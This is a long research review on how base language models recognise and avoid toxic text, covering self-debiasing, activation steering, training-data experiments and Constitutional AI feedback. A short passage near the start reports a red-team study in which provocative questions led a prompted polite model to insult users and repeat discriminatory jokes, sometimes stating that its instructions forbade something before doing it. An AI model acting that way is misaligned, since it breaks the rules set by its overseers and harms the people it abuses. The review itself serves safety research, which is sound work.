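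These results support the elicited account for avoidance. Base models could already write civil replies to hostile messages, and a short text was enough to make them do so more often. The results are weaker evidence that the models recognise toxic text, because a model could become less abusive by adopting the style of a polite assistant everywhere, without detecting whether any particular reply was toxic.

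The change was also easy to undo. Rae and colleagues describe a parallel study in which Gopher generated questions to provoke its polite version. The questions led the polite version to insult the user and repeat discriminatory jokes. In some replies, it mentioned that its instructions prohibited something and then did it anyway, so the rule affected what it wrote but did not always make it obey.

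### Self-debiasing

A polite prompt affects everything the model writes. Schick and colleagues devised a more selective method, called self-debiasing, that reduces the probability of particular words. It uses the model's own predictions to find those words and needs no labelled examples, list of banned words or change to the weights. For an opening x and an unwanted attribute y, it works as follows:

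1. The model computes the probability of each possible next word w after the opening, written p(w | x).
2. The program places an invitation in front of the opening, "The following text contains y:", with a description such as "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language" in place of y. The model computes the probabilities again. Call them p(w | invitation, x).
3. The program subtracts the second probability from the first: Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | invitation, x). A negative Δ means that the invitation made the word more likely.
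4. Words with a Δ of zero or more keep their original probability. The program multiplies the probability of every other word by e^(λΔ), which is less than 1, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a word has a probability of 0.04 after the opening and 0.10 after the invitation, Δ is −0.06. With λ = 50 the factor is e⁻³, or about 0.05, and the word's probability falls from 0.04 to about 0.002. With λ = 10 the factor would be 0.55, so the word would keep more than half its probability. With λ = 100 the formula gives a factor of 0.0025, but the researchers never let the factor fall below 0.01.

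Because the method subtracts probabilities instead of dividing them, it mainly affects words that are fairly likely. If the invitation raises a word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, a tenfold increase, Δ is only −0.0009 and the factor with λ = 50 is 0.96. The word from the first example nearly disappears, although it became only two and a half times as likely. This suits a method meant to change what the model writes, since the model would rarely choose the rare word anyway.

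To avoid several attributes at once, the program runs a separate prompt inviting each one and uses the most negative Δ for each word. Inviting the attribute, instead of asking the model to avoid it, prevents the problem with negation mentioned in the zero-shot section. The method also leaves the relative probabilities of the unpenalised words unchanged.

Schick and colleagues tested GPT2-XL on the 1,225 hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, each of which had led all five of the original models to write something highly toxic. They targeted all six Perspective attributes at once. The table shows the probability that a continuation had an attribute, according to Perspective, averaged over the six. It also shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how well the model still predicts ordinary writing. A perplexity of 17.5 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing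 among 17.5 equally likely tokens.

| Version of GPT2-XL | Average attribute probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 50 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| Self-debiasing with keywords, λ = 100 | 22.3% | 19.5 |
| 403 banned words | 27.2% | not reported |
| 403 banned words and self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 22.2% | not reported |
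| Further training on non-toxic text | 32.8% | 18.8 |
| Further training and self-debiasing, λ = 10 | 25.0% | 18.9 |

The weakest setting removed about a quarter of the unwanted output while barely raising perplexity, and the strongest removed more than half. The crowdworkers mentioned in the zero-shot section saw a similar reduction. With λ = 100, the average share of passages in which they found a given attribute fell from 25.2% to 12.7%. They also rated the self-debiased text slightly more fluent and coherent, so the higher perplexity did not make these passages read worse.

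### Does self-debiasing show that the model knows?

Schick and colleagues present self-debiasing as a use of the same internal knowledge that self-diagnosis measures. They reason that a model that can tell when text is toxic should be able to avoid writing it. The method's success shows that GPT2-XL has usable information about which words suit a description of toxicity, but the model might only associate certain vocabulary with that description. Prompting the model to write something violent should make "knife" and "blood" more likely even in a news report or a recipe, and the method would then suppress those words whether or not the finished sentence was violent. The researchers acknowledge that the method often suppresses harmless words.

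To test how much the model understood, Schick and colleagues replaced the full descriptions with eight keywords, such as "rude", "racist" and "violent", placed in brackets before the text. At a similar perplexity, the keywords did slightly worse, with an average attribute probability of 22.3%, compared with 20.8% for the descriptions. They conclude that pretrained models can make good use of descriptions that go beyond simple keywords.

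This is weak evidence that GPT2-XL understood the descriptions. The keywords alone achieved 17.1 points of the 18.6-point reduction. The two versions also differed in format, with one using a complete sentence and the other a list in brackets. The descriptions came from Perspective, which then scored the results. None of the eight keywords mentions swearing, yet the rate of profanity fell from 53.5% to 30.8%. A word like "rude" seems to affect related words too, as one would expect from associations between words. But a model with a concept of rudeness might behave the same way.

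Better evidence comes from the test in which the researchers blocked 403 offensive words. Self-debiasing still reduced the average from 27.2% to 22.2%, so it must have picked up something beyond the most obvious vocabulary. The human ratings also show that it did more than exploit Perspective's sensitivity to particular words.

A further experiment used CrowS-Pairs, a dataset of sentences that are prejudiced but not necessarily rude. The two sentences in each pair are nearly identical, but one is more stereotyped, as in "fat people can never really be attractive" and the same claim about thin people. A model with no preference for stereotypes would favour the more stereotyped sentence in 50% of pairs. RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, did so in 65.5%, and self-debiasing reduced this to 58.8%. For sexual orientation, though, the score rose from 64.3% to 67.9%. The researchers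 suggest that this happened because both sentences in a pair could be discriminatory, as in "You can't trust gay guys at all" and the same sentence about straight men. If so, the method may have been right to penalise both, even though this made its score worse.

One published example shows how the method can fail even if the model recognises the problem. The opening comes from a report of a threat and stops in the middle of the quotation, after a curse and the word "I". GPT2-XL continued with "'m going to kill you", repeated three times, and wrote exactly the same thing with λ = 10. The method probably failed because the threat was already the obvious continuation. It measures how much an invitation changes a prediction, and the invitation can't change much when the context already makes one continuation very likely. If a word has a probability of 0.90 without the invitation and 0.95 with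 it, Δ is only −0.05 and the factor is 0.61. After rescaling, the word still has a probability of about 0.85.

A more direct test of recognition would compare the penalty on the same word in different contexts, such as "shoot" in a basketball report and in a threat. If the penalty was much larger in the threat, vocabulary alone couldn't explain it. The published averages don't separate these cases. They support the narrower conclusion that a base model can use a one-sentence description, with no labelled examples, to halve the amount of text that people find offensive. By the measure of task complexity introduced earlier, that description is a very short program. This result fits the elicited account well, but the description may elicit less than a full concept of toxicity.

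### Steering with the model's internal activity

A newer method skips the description and reads the model's internal activity. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, call it SASA. They first run labelled toxic and non-toxic texts through the model and record the list of numbers that represents each text at its last token. They then find the average for each class, μ₁ for non-toxic and μ₂ for toxic, and the spread Σ that the two classes share. A new text with representation g counts as non-toxic if

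wᵀ(g − b) > 0, where w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)/2 and b = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2

The formula sets a flat boundary halfway between the two averages. While the model writes, the program calculates where each candidate token would put the text relative to the boundary. It raises the scores of tokens that would move the text further toward the non-toxic side, and a constant β controls how strongly.

On the difficult prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, Ko and colleagues report a toxicity score of 0.426 for their method, SASA, compared with 0.481 for an earlier method that used a separate reward model, at about the same perplexity. On AttaQ, a set of attack questions, SASA scored 0.142 and the earlier method scored 0.264. SASA reduced toxicity in both the base models and the instruction-tuned model they tested.

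The name "self-detoxifier" slightly overstates the model's role, because people supplied the labels that determine the boundary, whereas self-debiasing needs only a written description. SASA's success shows that a very simple rule can extract enough information from a model's activity to steer its writing while the text is still unfinished. It doesn't show that the model uses this information without that steering, and the model's ordinary output suggests that it doesn't use it to avoid toxic text.

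### Toxic output from base and tuned models

Developers generally train their chat models to write less toxic text, and recent comparisons confirm that the trained models do. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) tested four small models before and after their developers' tuning. They used 2,400 prompts, mostly from RealToxicityPrompts, including 1,000 chosen for severe toxicity. Each model wrote one continuation per prompt, always taking the most likely next token. A classifier counted a continuation as toxic if it abused people for characteristics such as ethnicity, religion or gender, a narrower definition than Perspective's.

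They also trained the tuned models a little further on Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 ordinary requests and answers with no intentionally toxic content. The table shows the share of toxic continuations at each stage.

| Model | Base | Tuned by developer | Tuned, then trained on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
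| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |

The developers' tuning reduced toxic output in all four models, most in the two Gemma models. Training on Dolly then reversed most or all of the reduction in every model except Llama 2, where the reduction had been smallest. Gemma 2B ended up more toxic than its base version. Because Dolly contains hardly any abuse to imitate, the models were probably reverting to what they had learned in pretraining. This suggests that the developers' tuning had suppressed a tendency to write toxic text without removing it. The study doesn't test whether the models' ability to recognise such text changed at any stage.

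A small study, *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026), found the same direction of change but very different rates. It used Perspective to compare base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. After toxic prompts, the toxicity probability fell from 98.75% for the base model to 62.79% for the tuned version of Llama, and from 99.50% to 79.26% for Mistral. After non-toxic prompts, it fell from 20.33% to 2.58% for Llama and from 21.67% to 4.67% for Mistral.

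Zhang and colleagues describe toxicity probability as an average score. This can't be right, because the Llama base model's toxicity probability is higher than its average maximum score of 0.84 in the same table. Toxicity probability is more likely to be the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation, as in the original RealToxicityPrompts test.

The difference in the number of attempts would explain most of the gap between the two studies. On the 1,000 severe prompts used by Hawkins and colleagues, the Llama 3.1 base model wrote toxic text 14% of the time. With 25 independent attempts per prompt at that rate, it would produce at least one toxic continuation for about 98% of prompts. A toxicity rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts, and it also depends on the choice of prompts and classifier.

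Neither study separates instruction tuning from preference training, since the tuned versions may have had both. Jain and colleagues sorted their 62 models into base, instruction-tuned and preference-tuned groups. Base models were the most toxic, with an average Perspective score of 0.281. The other two groups scored clearly lower and barely differed from each other. Toxicity also differed little among models trained on the same preference data with different methods, including DPO.

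The preference-tuned group was not much less toxic than the instruction-tuned one, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from learning to imitate good answers rather than from preference training. But group averages can't separate the effects of the two stages, because the groups contained different models from different developers, and some instruction datasets include answers written by chatbots that had already been through preference training.

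The same study also measured the correlation between the toxicity of the prompt and that of the continuation. It was 0.65 for base models, 0.44 for instruction-tuned models and 0.49 for preference-tuned models. For the preference-tuned models, the correlation was 0.43 among mild prompts but only 0.16 among highly toxic ones. To treat the two kinds of prompt so differently, these models must have been able to tell them apart, at least roughly. The base models' continuations also depended on this difference, but they responded to toxic prompts with toxic text of their own.

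## Training-data experiments: where the recognition comes from

If base models learn to recognise toxic text in pretraining, changing the pretraining data should change how well they recognise it. Researchers have tested this by removing toxic text, adding more of it, labelling it, and including it as input without training the model to generate it.

A base model could learn to recognise toxic text from two kinds of web text. The first is abuse itself, because a model that predicts a lot of it learns which words, targets and tones go together. The second is people's reactions to abuse, such as the complaints and moderators' warnings mentioned in the first section. These reactions connect abuse with words like "rude" and "hateful", and the model needs that connection to answer a zero-shot question about toxicity.

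These two sources are hard to separate because they often appear in the same document. A filter that deletes a forum thread for its insults also deletes the replies that object to them, and it may delete a news report for quoting a slur.

### Removing toxic documents

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of two large text collections, C4 and the Pile. To filter out toxic text, they scored the documents with Perspective and removed those above a threshold, which ranged from 0.95 to a very strict 0.3. An "inverse" filter removed the least toxic documents, those scoring below 0.06. They also tried removing every document that contained a word from a banned list.

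The experiments measured recognition on three datasets. SBIC contains offensive posts, ToxiGen contains subtle hostility towards minority groups, and DynaHate contains hate speech and harmless text designed to be hard for classifiers. The table shows AUC, multiplied by 100, for the models trained on C4. The last column shows the toxicity probability, as a percentage, for toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

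| Filter | Data kept | SBIC | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 3 | DynaHate, round 4 | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 92.2% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 87.8% |
| None | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 84.6% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | 71.3% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | 65.2% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | 55.0% |
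| Banned words | 78.6% | 89.8 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 74.7% |

The strictest filter lowered the average AUC from 88.9 to 84.3. Most of the loss was on DynaHate, and ToxiGen scores hardly changed. Filtering reduced the models' toxic output much more than their ability to learn to recognise toxic text.

These AUC figures come from models that Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned separately on each dataset's training examples. The models learned from the labels what the annotators counted as toxic, so the scores can't show how well the same models would have answered a question straight after pretraining. They do show that fine-tuning didn't erase the effects of the pretraining data. Longpre and colleagues say they can't establish how well their findings carry over to prompting, although they suspect a strong correlation.

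Some of the differences are also small enough to be noise. The model trained on unfiltered C4 scores 91.2 on SBIC in the table above but 93.1 in the paper's results for another set of filters. That 1.9-point gap is bigger than the effect of most toxicity filters on SBIC. The average over all four tests is nearly the same in both sets of results (88.9 and 88.8), so the drop of more than 4 points under the strictest filter is probably real. The inverse filter's gain of 1.2 points is less certain. On the Pile, the strictest filter also lowered recognition, but only about half as much.

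Having less text to learn from can't fully explain the damage done by a filter that removes 39% of the documents. When the researchers kept only the 45.6% of C4 that most resembled sources such as Wikipedia and books, the average AUC rose to 90.3.

The researchers also removed one type of source at a time from the Pile. Dropping books, which made up 6.9% of the data, lowered recognition by 1.3%. Dropping a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, also 6.9%, lowered it by 1.5%, and dropping a general web crawl four times as large lowered it by 1.9%. Removing the "social" category made no real difference, but this is weak evidence about abusive forums because the category was small and contained material such as subtitles, company emails and technical chat logs.

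Longpre and colleagues found the highest concentrations of text that Perspective scored as toxic in web pages and books. Novels also describe how characters respond to insults, and web pages include reports and complaints about abuse. The losses could come from removing the toxic text itself or from removing these responses to it.

### Testing filtered models with prompts

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues tested recognition without fine-tuning. They trained models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, then put 32 labelled SBIC posts in the prompt. Some of the same researchers had used this prompting method in the few-shot tests described earlier.

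Perspective gave 4.14% of the training samples a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. When the researchers replaced these samples with non-toxic ones, the average AUC on four SBIC questions rose by 2.5% compared with ordinary training, and by 11.5% in a model with 8.3 billion parameters. Longpre and colleagues found the opposite effect, with models recognising toxic text less well after it was removed from their training data.

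In a separate experiment, deleting the most toxic 2.5% of documents without replacing them lowered the 357-million-parameter model's AUC by 8%. It's hard to see why deleting 2.5% of the documents would do so much harm if replacing 4.14% of the samples does none. One possibility is that the smaller models were close to guessing, where scores are unreliable. In the earlier few-shot tests, a 1.3-billion-parameter model had an AUC of about 0.6 on offensiveness. At that level, a 2.5% gain adds only 0.015 to the AUC, and an 8% loss subtracts about 0.05.

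Prabhumoye and colleagues suggest another explanation for the gain: toxic sentences are more surprising to a model that has rarely seen any. Unfamiliarity might help a model pick them out. But rare dialects and technical jargon are unfamiliar too, so a model that relied on surprise alone would make many mistakes.

The study also tried adding labels to the training text instead of filtering it. One version put a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" before 90% of the toxic samples and a matching sentence before 90% of the least toxic ones. Another added a score, such as "toxicity: 0.5". The labels are an artificial form of commentary on abuse, so they should help if commentary is an important source of recognition. The sentences raised average AUC by 1.3% and the scores raised it by 1.4%, both less than replacement did. At 8.3 billion parameters, the sentences produced a gain of 12.7%, slightly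 more than replacement.

Starting a prompt with a non-toxic sentence label reduced the toxicity probability of the models' writing by about 61%, compared with 17% for replacing toxic samples. The models had learned to associate the labels with the posts.

The order of the training text may explain why this connection improved recognition so little. Each label came before its post, so the models learned to predict posts from labels, but they were tested on predicting labels from posts. The generative method from the zero-shot section would have been a fairer test.

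### Adding text from 4chan

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to the training data instead of removing it. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, a lightly moderated anonymous forum. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, and they trained each version twice. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so the total rose from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens as the share of 4chan text increased.

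To test recognition, the researchers asked each base model yes/no questions about ToxiGen statements, with four worked examples in the prompt. The models did consistently better as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose, although the models with more 4chan text had also trained on more text overall. This is more direct evidence about base models than Longpre and colleagues' scores, which came from fine-tuned models.

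Toxic text also became easier to distinguish from other text using the model's internal activity. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activity of each attention head, a component that combines information from different parts of a text. Average accuracy was about 1 percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained on C4 alone, a small but statistically significant difference. The researchers considered the increase in the number of heads with especially high accuracy more important, because those heads are the most useful for steering the model.

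They explain the change through what they call entanglement. A network usually has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some features must share directions. If vᵢ is the direction for feature i, with length 1, its entanglement is

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all other features j

A feature's entanglement is 0 when its direction is perpendicular to every other feature's, and 1 when it lies along the same line as another's. In a tiny network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, rare features were more entangled than common ones, and adding training data for them reduced the difference. If toxicity is rare in the training data, its direction may overlap with those of unrelated concepts, and steering the model away from toxicity would disturb those concepts too. The tiny network learned artificial sequences rather than language, so it shows only that this explanation is possible.

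To test steering, Li and colleagues shifted the activity of 30 attention heads away from the toxic direction while the model wrote. They also tried prompting the model for respectful output, instruction tuning, and preference training with DPO. The table shows average Perspective scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for text the model wrote in response to two sets of prompts.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
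|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Respectful prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Instruction tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The model trained with 4chan text wrote more toxic text than the model trained without it when neither was treated, but less under every treatment. Steering helped most at 10% 4chan text, although recognition kept improving at higher percentages.

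Strong steering damaged general text prediction more in the 4chan model than in the C4 model. Average prediction error on ordinary web text rose from 2.62 to 3.23 in the 4chan model and from 2.60 to 2.88 in the C4 model. It is therefore fairer to compare the models' toxicity scores at settings that do similar damage. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model had a lower toxicity score with weak steering than the C4 model had with strong steering, and with far less damage. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model had little or no advantage at a similar level of damage.

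The DPO results bear most directly on the dispute about preference training. The same preference data lowered the C4 model's ToxiGen score by 2.5 points and the 4chan model's by 22. The effect of the preference data thus depended heavily on the pretraining data, which fits the elicited account better than the instilled account, under which preference data should matter most. But these scores measure output, and the difference may have a simpler explanation, which is that DPO has more to reduce in a model that assigns more probability to abuse.

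The 4chan posts came from the site's "politically incorrect" board, where hostility towards minorities is common. ToxiGen is also about hostility towards minorities, so the models may have improved on it partly because they had been trained on more text about that subject. The threads contain replies as well as attacks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of abuse from the effect of reactions to it.

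### Reading abuse without learning to write it

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, came closer to separating the two. In ordinary pretraining, a model reads toxic text and also learns to predict it. Their method, SLUNG, lets the model read the toxic parts of a document but trains it to predict only the rest. In the simplest version, the training penalty is

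L(θ) = −Σ (1 − lᵢ) log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is a token, and lᵢ is 1 if a classifier has marked the token as toxic and 0 otherwise. Suppose a thread has an insult followed by "Please keep this civil." The insult adds nothing to the penalty, so the model isn't trained to write it. But the insult is still in the context when the model predicts the reply, and the model predicts better if it represents the insult in a way that makes the reply likely.

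The researchers started from a nearly finished version of OLMo 1B, a model whose developers had filtered toxic text from the training data. They continued pretraining it on about 4 billion tokens, about 5% of which came from Reddit documents that had failed the original toxicity filter. To measure recognition, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, using 8,000 labelled comments from CivilComments, and calculated AUC on 2,000 others.

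They compared several ways of using the Reddit documents:

| Training | Toxic sentences | Non-toxic sentences | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo 1B | Absent | Absent | Lowest |
| Non-toxic sentences only | Absent | Model learns to predict them | No improvement |
| Ordinary pretraining | Model learns to predict them | Model learns to predict them | Better |
| SLUNG | Model only reads them | Model learns to predict them | Best |

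Recognition improved when SLUNG showed the model toxic Reddit text but trained it to predict only the non-toxic sentences around it. Training on those non-toxic sentences alone didn't help, so the improvement didn't come just from getting used to Reddit. A model can probably learn about abuse from people's reactions only if it also sees what they are reacting to. It doesn't seem to need to learn to write the abuse, since SLUNG led to better recognition than ordinary pretraining on the same documents and much less toxic output.

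Another version of SLUNG lowered the probability of the most toxic tokens. It also did better than ordinary pretraining, but it is weaker evidence about what ordinary text can teach. Unlike the simpler version, it trains the model to make specific words less likely, which gives the model information from the toxicity classifier.

The experiment doesn't prove that reactions generally matter more than abuse. The model had almost finished pretraining and had probably already been trained on many discussions of abuse. Non-toxic sentences also had to meet a very strict limit, a classifier score below 0.0001, so complaints that used words like "racist" may have counted as possibly toxic. If so, the non-toxic sentences lacked some of the most useful reactions. As with fine-tuning, training a classifier on 8,000 labels shows that the model has the information, but not that a prompt would elicit it.

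Wang and colleagues also varied the amount of toxic text in shorter training runs. Recognition improved as the amount increased, under both SLUNG and ordinary pretraining. Later instruction tuning raised all the models' recognition scores but did not make up for the differences in pretraining, and the models trained with SLUNG still had the best combination of recognition and low toxicity.

### Replacing harmful text with explanations

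Another way to test the value of commentary is to keep it and remove the original harmful text. *Safety Pretraining* used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages, keeping useful facts and explaining why the material was harmful. It also turned some of the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used this data to train models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Three models received it from the start, after 20% of training and after 60%, respectively, and trained only on text rated safe until then. A fourth trained only on safe text. For some versions, the researchers also inserted a special marker at random points in harmful pages.

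Introducing the data earlier made it easier for a simple classifier to separate safe from unsafe web text using the model's final layer. The effect was strongest with the markers, which is partly expected because they labelled the harmful pages. The versions with only rewritten pages and refusals are more interesting. If they also make unsafe text easier to separate, explanations can partly replace the original text in teaching the model to recognise unsafe text.

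Unlike the other tests, this one used pages that GPT-4o-mini had rated for safety in general, so an unsafe page might contain dangerous instructions but no abuse. A model could therefore separate safe pages from unsafe ones well and still fail to recognise insults.

The model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue harmful requests, under ordinary sampling and before any instruction tuning. Sam and colleagues see this as support for earlier findings that a model never trained on harmful content may not understand it. The result is indirect evidence about recognition, because the other models, unlike this one, had been trained to refuse during pretraining.

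### What developers' choices suggest

Comparisons between published models are less reliable than these experiments because the models differ in many ways besides their data. Some of these comparisons still help test researchers' explanations for good and bad results.

Filtering of offensive content from the training data probably doesn't explain why GPT-2 did poorly on hateful posts, although Wang and Chang suspected this. Longpre and colleagues' overview of well-known models lists no toxicity filter for GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on web pages linked from popular Reddit posts. The overview does list one for T5, the best model in Schick and colleagues' self-diagnosis test. Google trained T5 on a version of C4 from which it had deleted every page containing a word on a banned list.

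T5's success shows that a model can recognise toxic text well after this kind of filtering, but not that it can do so without having read any. A word list misses threats, sneers and calmly worded prejudice, as well as many complaints about them. When Longpre and colleagues applied the same list to C4, the average AUC fell by only about 1.6 points, and the resulting model still wrote something toxic after three quarters of the toxic prompts. T5's advantages in size and architecture could easily outweigh a loss that small.

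Word lists may do more harm to a model's judgement of particular groups. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) cites earlier research that linked C4's filtering to fewer mentions of groups vulnerable to discrimination. If a filter deletes many harmless pages about gay people, for example, abuse may make up a larger share of what remains. A model could then learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity, the error Gopher made with comments about Muslims.

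The OPT team attributed their model's good few-shot results to its training on unmoderated social media. The SLUNG experiment makes that explanation look more plausible. Both projects used data from the same archive of Reddit posts, and Wang and colleagues found that the toxic part of that data improved recognition in a much smaller model. But the rest of OPT's training data also differed from GPT-3's, and the original comparison between the two models was already doubtful.

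Longpre and colleagues advise developers to prioritise recognition during pretraining and to reduce toxic output afterwards. Not all developers follow this advice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering of sexual and other harmful content before pretraining, followed by separate safety training. The later training may have to teach such a model some of what the filter removed, so this model could be a better place to look for recognition learned in post-training than one trained on unfiltered web text.

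## Base models as judges in AI-feedback harmlessness training

In the tests so far, researchers mostly compared a base model's verdicts with existing labels. In AI-feedback training, developers instead use a model's verdicts as the labels for training a chatbot. If a base model can supply useful labels about harm, it must have learned a good deal about harm in pretraining.

In *Constitutional AI*, the best-known version of this approach, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without asking people to label any answers as harmful. Instead, they wrote a "constitution", a short list of principles for judging answers. Harm here is broader than toxic text and includes polite advice on how to shoplift as well as rude and racist answers.

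### Which model did each job

The critic in Constitutional AI was a model that Anthropic had already trained with RLHF, rather than a base model. For that training, people had compared answers only on helpfulness, so this "helpful-only" model followed instructions well, including many harmful ones. People sometimes summarise the method as a base model criticising itself, which is an easy mistake because the paper's abstract mentions "self-critiques" and then fine-tuning "the original model".

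The first stage had four steps:

1. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. A pretrained model, given some of these as examples, wrote another 140,335.
2. The helpful-only model answered each prompt, often harmfully.
3. The same model criticised its answer according to a principle and then rewrote it. It did this four times for each prompt, with a randomly chosen principle each time.
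4. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. They mixed in the helpful-only model's answers to ordinary requests to keep the new model useful.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model, usually a pretrained model with no further training, judged which was less harmful. The researchers fitted a preference model (another name for a reward model) to 182,831 of these judgements and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. They then used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to give answers that the preference model scored highly.

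| Job | Model | Base model? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing extra harmful prompts | Pretrained model | Yes |
| Answering, criticising and rewriting | Helpful-only RLHF model | No |
| Learning from the rewritten answers | Pretrained model | Only at the start |
| Writing pairs of answers | Model fine-tuned on the rewritten answers | No |
| Judging pairs directly | Pretrained model | Yes |
| Judging pairs after written reasoning | Helpful-only RLHF model | No |

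The evidence about base models therefore comes mainly from their direct judgements of pairs. The critiques came from a model that had been through preference training, although not on labels about harm.

### The test behind the method

Before relying on a model's verdicts, Bai and colleagues tested whether language models could pick the better of two replies. The test had 438 conversations between a person and an assistant, each ending with two possible replies. Of these, 221 came from the earlier Anthropic study by Askell and colleagues, who had written about 50 comparisons each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a miscellaneous category. Models could by then choose the better reply in well over 90% of these comparisons, so Bai and colleagues wrote 217 harder ones. Most of the new comparisons were about subtle kinds of harm, and in some an evasive reply was worse than one that was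 both harmless and helpful.

The two studies used the comparisons differently. Askell and colleagues measured how much the question raised the probability of each reply, rather than asking the model for a verdict, and counted the model as correct if the better reply scored higher. The calculation is much like the correction for competing wordings described earlier. It measures which reply the model is more inclined to give, so it is closer to a test of avoidance than of recognition. Larger models did somewhat better even without a special prompt. Prompting with the 14 polite conversations described in the section on generation tests improved the scores further, including on harmlessness.

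Bai and colleagues instead presented the two replies as options in a multiple-choice question, which tests recognition more directly. They compared the results with those of preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Pretrained models improved with size. Letting a model reason in writing before it answered helped the larger ones significantly, and averaging over five samples of reasoning helped slightly more. At 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the multiple-choice judges still performed slightly worse than the preference models, but the researchers expected larger judges to match them. They used both pretrained and helpful-only models as judges, so some of the gain from written reasoning may depend on RLHF.

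The preference models had been through pretraining too. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic built such models. The team started with language models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters, trained them on public data containing signs of people's preferences, and then fine-tuned them on crowdworkers' comparisons. The gap between the two kinds of judge therefore shows roughly how much this extra training added to what a prompt could already bring out. Because larger judges could close that gap, the extra training probably didn't create the ability to tell better replies from worse ones.

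The test is an imperfect measure of recognition. Anthropic researchers wrote the replies and decided which were better, so a high score means agreement with a small group of people. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try to separate good behaviour from general ability in their comparisons. A model could get some of them right by noticing which reply was more accurate, without recognising any harm. With 438 comparisons, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of almost 4 percentage points, so small differences between judges could be due to chance.

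Choosing between two replies also requires no threshold. This suits base models, since many of those covered in earlier sections ranked texts better than they labelled them.

### Identifying and classifying harm

Bai and colleagues ran two further tests that were only about harm. Both used conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke an assistant into harmful behaviour.

For the first test, the researchers selected 254 conversations, half harmful and half ethical, from those that both the crowdworker and an independent reviewer had placed at one end of the harmfulness scale. They then asked models whether the assistant's behaviour had been harmful. The person in the conversation was usually trying to cause harm in both halves, so a model had to work out who had written what rather than just look for ugly words or criminal plans. The researchers suspect that this made the task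 harder for small models and for models given no examples. Examples and written reasoning both improved the results significantly.

Like Schick and colleagues, the researchers made the test easier by leaving out answers from the middle of the scale, so the results provide little evidence about borderline answers.

In the other test, the model chose one of nine labels for the type of harm in each of 287 harmful conversations, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time. The models had no training for either task. Bai and colleagues conclude from the results that AI judges should become more useful for identifying harm as models improve.

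### From a verdict to a training label

To label a pair of answers, the researchers gave the pretrained feedback model a prompt with these parts, in order:

1. a few solved examples of the same task;
2. the conversation up to the point where the assistant replies;
3. one of 16 principles, chosen at random;
4. the two answers, marked (A) and (B);
5. the words "The answer is:".

Under one principle, the feedback model was to judge which answer was less harmful and choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. Under another, it was to compare the answers for toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias. None of the principles defines toxicity, so the model had to rely on its pretraining and the solved examples for the meaning of the word.

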